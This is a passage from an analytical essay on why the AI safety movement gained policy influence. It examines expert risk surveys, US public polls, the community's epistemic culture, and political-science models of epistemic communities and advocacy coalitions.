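The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle row shows answers about losing control of AI, which is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. It cannot be more likely than all the ways together, but the people who were asked about it gave higher answers. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a much more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question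 was asked.

Other answers make it hard to describe these researchers as supporters of the safety movement. About 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Slightly more preferred faster progress (38%) than slower (35%), and 55% thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information concerned the most researchers, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most did want society to give safety research a higher priority (70% in 2023 and, according to Alexander, 72% in the 2024 survey). But the definition of safety research was broad, and one version of the question included work on bias.

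Critics object to both the survey's questions and its origins. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed extinction and pointed to effective altruism's preoccupation with such scenarios. The first objection has some force, because wording affects the answers. Grace responds to the second in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. A sceptic could answer that the money has been easy to find because funders like the results.

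Low participation is a more serious worry, because people who fear AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. About 58% of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. For that share to fall below half among everyone invited, it would have to be under about 49% among the people who did not reply:

(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.578) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.486.

A fairly modest difference between the people who replied and those who did not could therefore bring the true median below 5%. But for the share who hold this view to fall below a quarter, fewer than one in five of those who did not reply would have to hold it. The bias would have to be very large for only a fringe of researchers to take the risk seriously.

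AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is small. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, and they had no obvious reason to take part out of alarm.

AI Impacts also found a median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes in 2016, when Open Philanthropy had barely begun funding AI safety, so its grants cannot explain that result. Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's writing may have influenced some of the answers. But AI safety's best-known figures are far more worried than the typical researcher. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Researchers generally agree with the safety groups that the danger deserves attention, but many disagree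 with them about how large it is.

Two newer surveys found concern among other kinds of expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In late 2025, its 272 participants gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing much changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold. Assuming practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, and three of these (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power) are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

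The second survey, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), polled 111 people who work on national security. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so the results are weak evidence that people outside the movement agree with it.

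### What the public thinks

Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025, and Hendrix collected five polls from 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another poll that Politico commissioned.

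| Poll | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Fox News | January 23–26, 2026 | 59% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly |
| Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2026 | 55% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop |
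| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27, 2026 | 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop until someone could evaluate safety |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5, 2026 | 71% thought AI was advancing too quickly |

The poll questions are too different for these figures to show a rise from January to October. The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls were only about a week apart, yet their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac offered a reason for slowing down, to evaluate safety, while CBS News offered none. The change from 59% in the Fox News poll to 71% in October could likewise come from asking about AI itself instead of its use.

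The London firm Public First, which is not the American political network of that name, conducted Politico's poll. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. More respondents supported pausing AI development (48%) than continuing it (31%).

The AP-NORC poll is one of the more reliable polls because it used a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a priority, with similar shares in both parties. Just as many want it to protect workers, and 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. These answers are as consistent with a trade union's agenda as with a safety group's.

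Public agreement helps explain why legislators supported safety bills and why the Senate dropped the moratorium on state laws. It explains much less of the influence the groups gained in 2023, which came through private meetings. Voters also rank other issues far higher, and they do not choose which think tank drafts an executive order. David Sacks would add that safety donors created this public opinion. The polls can't rule this out, since even the one from 2025 followed years of advocacy, but he would need evidence that people who encountered the campaign became more worried than those who did not.

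### A close community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety holds together as a community. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularised the term by comparing the very different habits of particle physicists and molecular biologists.

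Ahmed and colleagues traced the origins of the community's main ideas and analysed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that once-separate groups interested in effective altruism, long-term risk and AI had merged into one community with shared values and methods, and that its social life and research strengthen each other. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads the forums, chooses a career to reduce the risk from AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers on the same forums. Forecasts can add to the effect, because a prediction that powerful AI is near makes such a career look urgent.

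Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations and take the community's ideas with them. This would produce much of what critics call coordination, even among people who have not spoken for years.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics. The co-authorship figures in *Mind the Gap!* suggest that researchers in both fields mostly write with others in their own field. Prizes also do not always go to work that agrees with the funder. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk, one of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

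Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends in the community for nearly two decades, thinks the real problem is its standards of evidence. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) accepts that the community's aims are mostly good, but argues that its members are skilled at expressing uncertainty within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. Someone can move from 80% to 60% confidence without asking whether a probability is the right way to think about the matter, or who is entitled to decide which futures count. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reached a related conclusion in *AI going rogue?*, an academic review. They want less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people actually use AI.

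Grace's survey supports Rao because a change of wording doubled the median, which a reader who sees only "5%" would not guess. But Grace and colleagues deliberately tested for this weakness and published it, which counts against him.

People inside the field make more practical complaints. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences and journals, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Many of them publish instead on the AI Alignment Forum, which admits people only after existing members have come to trust them. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for research that tries to work out what happens inside a model "misguided". He attributed that enthusiasm to the preferences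 of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

Transformer also quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language in chimpanzees read too much into their gestures. The researchers quoted worry that concerned colleagues are "naturally prone to over-interpret" results as signs of rogue behaviour, especially when the same few people write most of the papers. This matters for policy because legislators cannot easily tell whether a finding has been confirmed by many independent teams or repeated by a few close colleagues.

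The usual defence of publishing outside academic venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Readers of the article replied that most MATS scholars do publish at the main conferences and that universities might look no better in a fair comparison. One reader mentioned that the *AI 2027* team, which published a scenario of very rapid progress, collaborates closely with the *AI as Normal Technology* team, whose essay rejects such scenarios.

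There is also plenty of disagreement within the community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, found more than expected. The interviewer had asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, which probably brought out differences they would not have mentioned to a funder.

### Epistemic communities and advocacy coalitions

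Political scientists have studied groups like this for decades, usually without assuming wrongdoing. In 1992 Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, ways of judging what is true, and a policy goal. Haas thought such networks matter most when officials are uncertain, because officials then ask experts for help working out their own interests.

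His best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean. In the 1970s and 1980s, a network of ecologists and marine scientists advised governments around the sea, and some of its members took posts in national ministries. Haas found that governments in which the network was strong, including Egypt's and Algeria's, came to support tougher controls. He saw this as governments learning from people who knew more, though a hostile observer could have called it capture through government appointments.

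AI safety has the shared values, causal beliefs and policy goals that Haas described, but it is doubtful that it has the recognised expertise. Marine biologists had the backing of an established science, while many AI safety researchers publish outside peer review. The typical AI researcher also does not share their estimates of the danger.

In Paul Sabatier's model, which dates from the late 1980s, an advocacy coalition can include officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners who share basic beliefs about a problem and coordinate to a significant degree over many years. Members need not be experts. Sabatier expected most policy fields to contain two or more competing coalitions, and large policy changes to come mainly from outside shocks such as an election or a disaster. American AI policy since 2023 resembles this model. The safety groups and Leading the Future each have donors,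 friendly officials and sympathetic writers, and policy changed most after Trump's election and after AI models became a security problem.

One episode fits Sabatier's theory less well. He expected coalitions to bargain over details and hold on to their central beliefs. In June 2026 the leading safety groups turned down a federal draft with rules on catastrophic risk, their central concern, to protect state laws.

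Sabatier and his colleagues also noticed what they called the "devil shift" in a study of land disputes around Lake Tahoe. People in a long conflict tend to overestimate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. If the same is true of AI policy, we should expect Sacks to overestimate the power of effective altruists, and safety advocates to overestimate the power of a16z, however strong either really is.

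In both models, shared funding, shared beliefs and movement between jobs are normal features of politics. To show capture, a critic also needs evidence of control over decisions.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they imply different outcomes when funding or political access changes. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment with funding. The movement suddenly lost one of its largest donors, but Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the community was "still going strong", and its greatest influence in Washington came the following year. The test is imperfect because Open Philanthropy kept funding the movement. The change of president in January 2025 was a better test of access, since the groups lost most of their White House allies at once.

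The predictions labelled "fits", "mixed" or "does not fit" in the table can be checked against available evidence, though often only one or two cases. The other predictions have not been checked.

| Explanation | Timing | Disagreement inside the field | After funding or access is lost | Experts without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early entry | Influence peaks when officials first need advice, then fades (fits) | No clear prediction | Early proposals survive in later laws (fits: the computing threshold in California's SB 53) | They arrive later with proposals of their own (unchecked) |
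| Scarce experts and funders | Influence fades as other experts and donors appear (unchecked) | Few people criticise the main funder openly (unchecked) | Officials and companies keep using the same experts (mixed: companies chose METR, but officials looked elsewhere) | Those given equal access do the work equally well (unchecked) |
| Incidents and progress | Influence rises after incidents, even under hostile officials (fits 2026, but not 2025) | Disputes about the danger narrow after incidents (unchecked) | Influence returns with the next incident (fits) | They grow more worried as AI advances (does not fit 2022–2023; unchecked since the 2026 incidents) |
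| Expert and public agreement | Policy follows opinion (mixed: several state laws, no broad federal one) | People agree that the risk is real but not on its size (fits) | Support for safety rules continues (unchecked, since the largest funder never stopped) | Many share the concern (fits) |
| Close community | Members propose similar remedies before and after a crisis (fits) | Members share premises and argue about strategy (mixed: interviews found wider disagreement) | The community outlives a major donor (fits) | They are less worried than members (fits) |
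| Capture | Rules follow grants and appointments (mixed: fits 2023, but not 2026) | The groups agree on what to demand (does not fit) | Influence ends with access (mixed: it fell in Washington but lasted in the states) | They would choose clearly different policies (mixed: most wanted more safety research, but few wanted much slower progress) |
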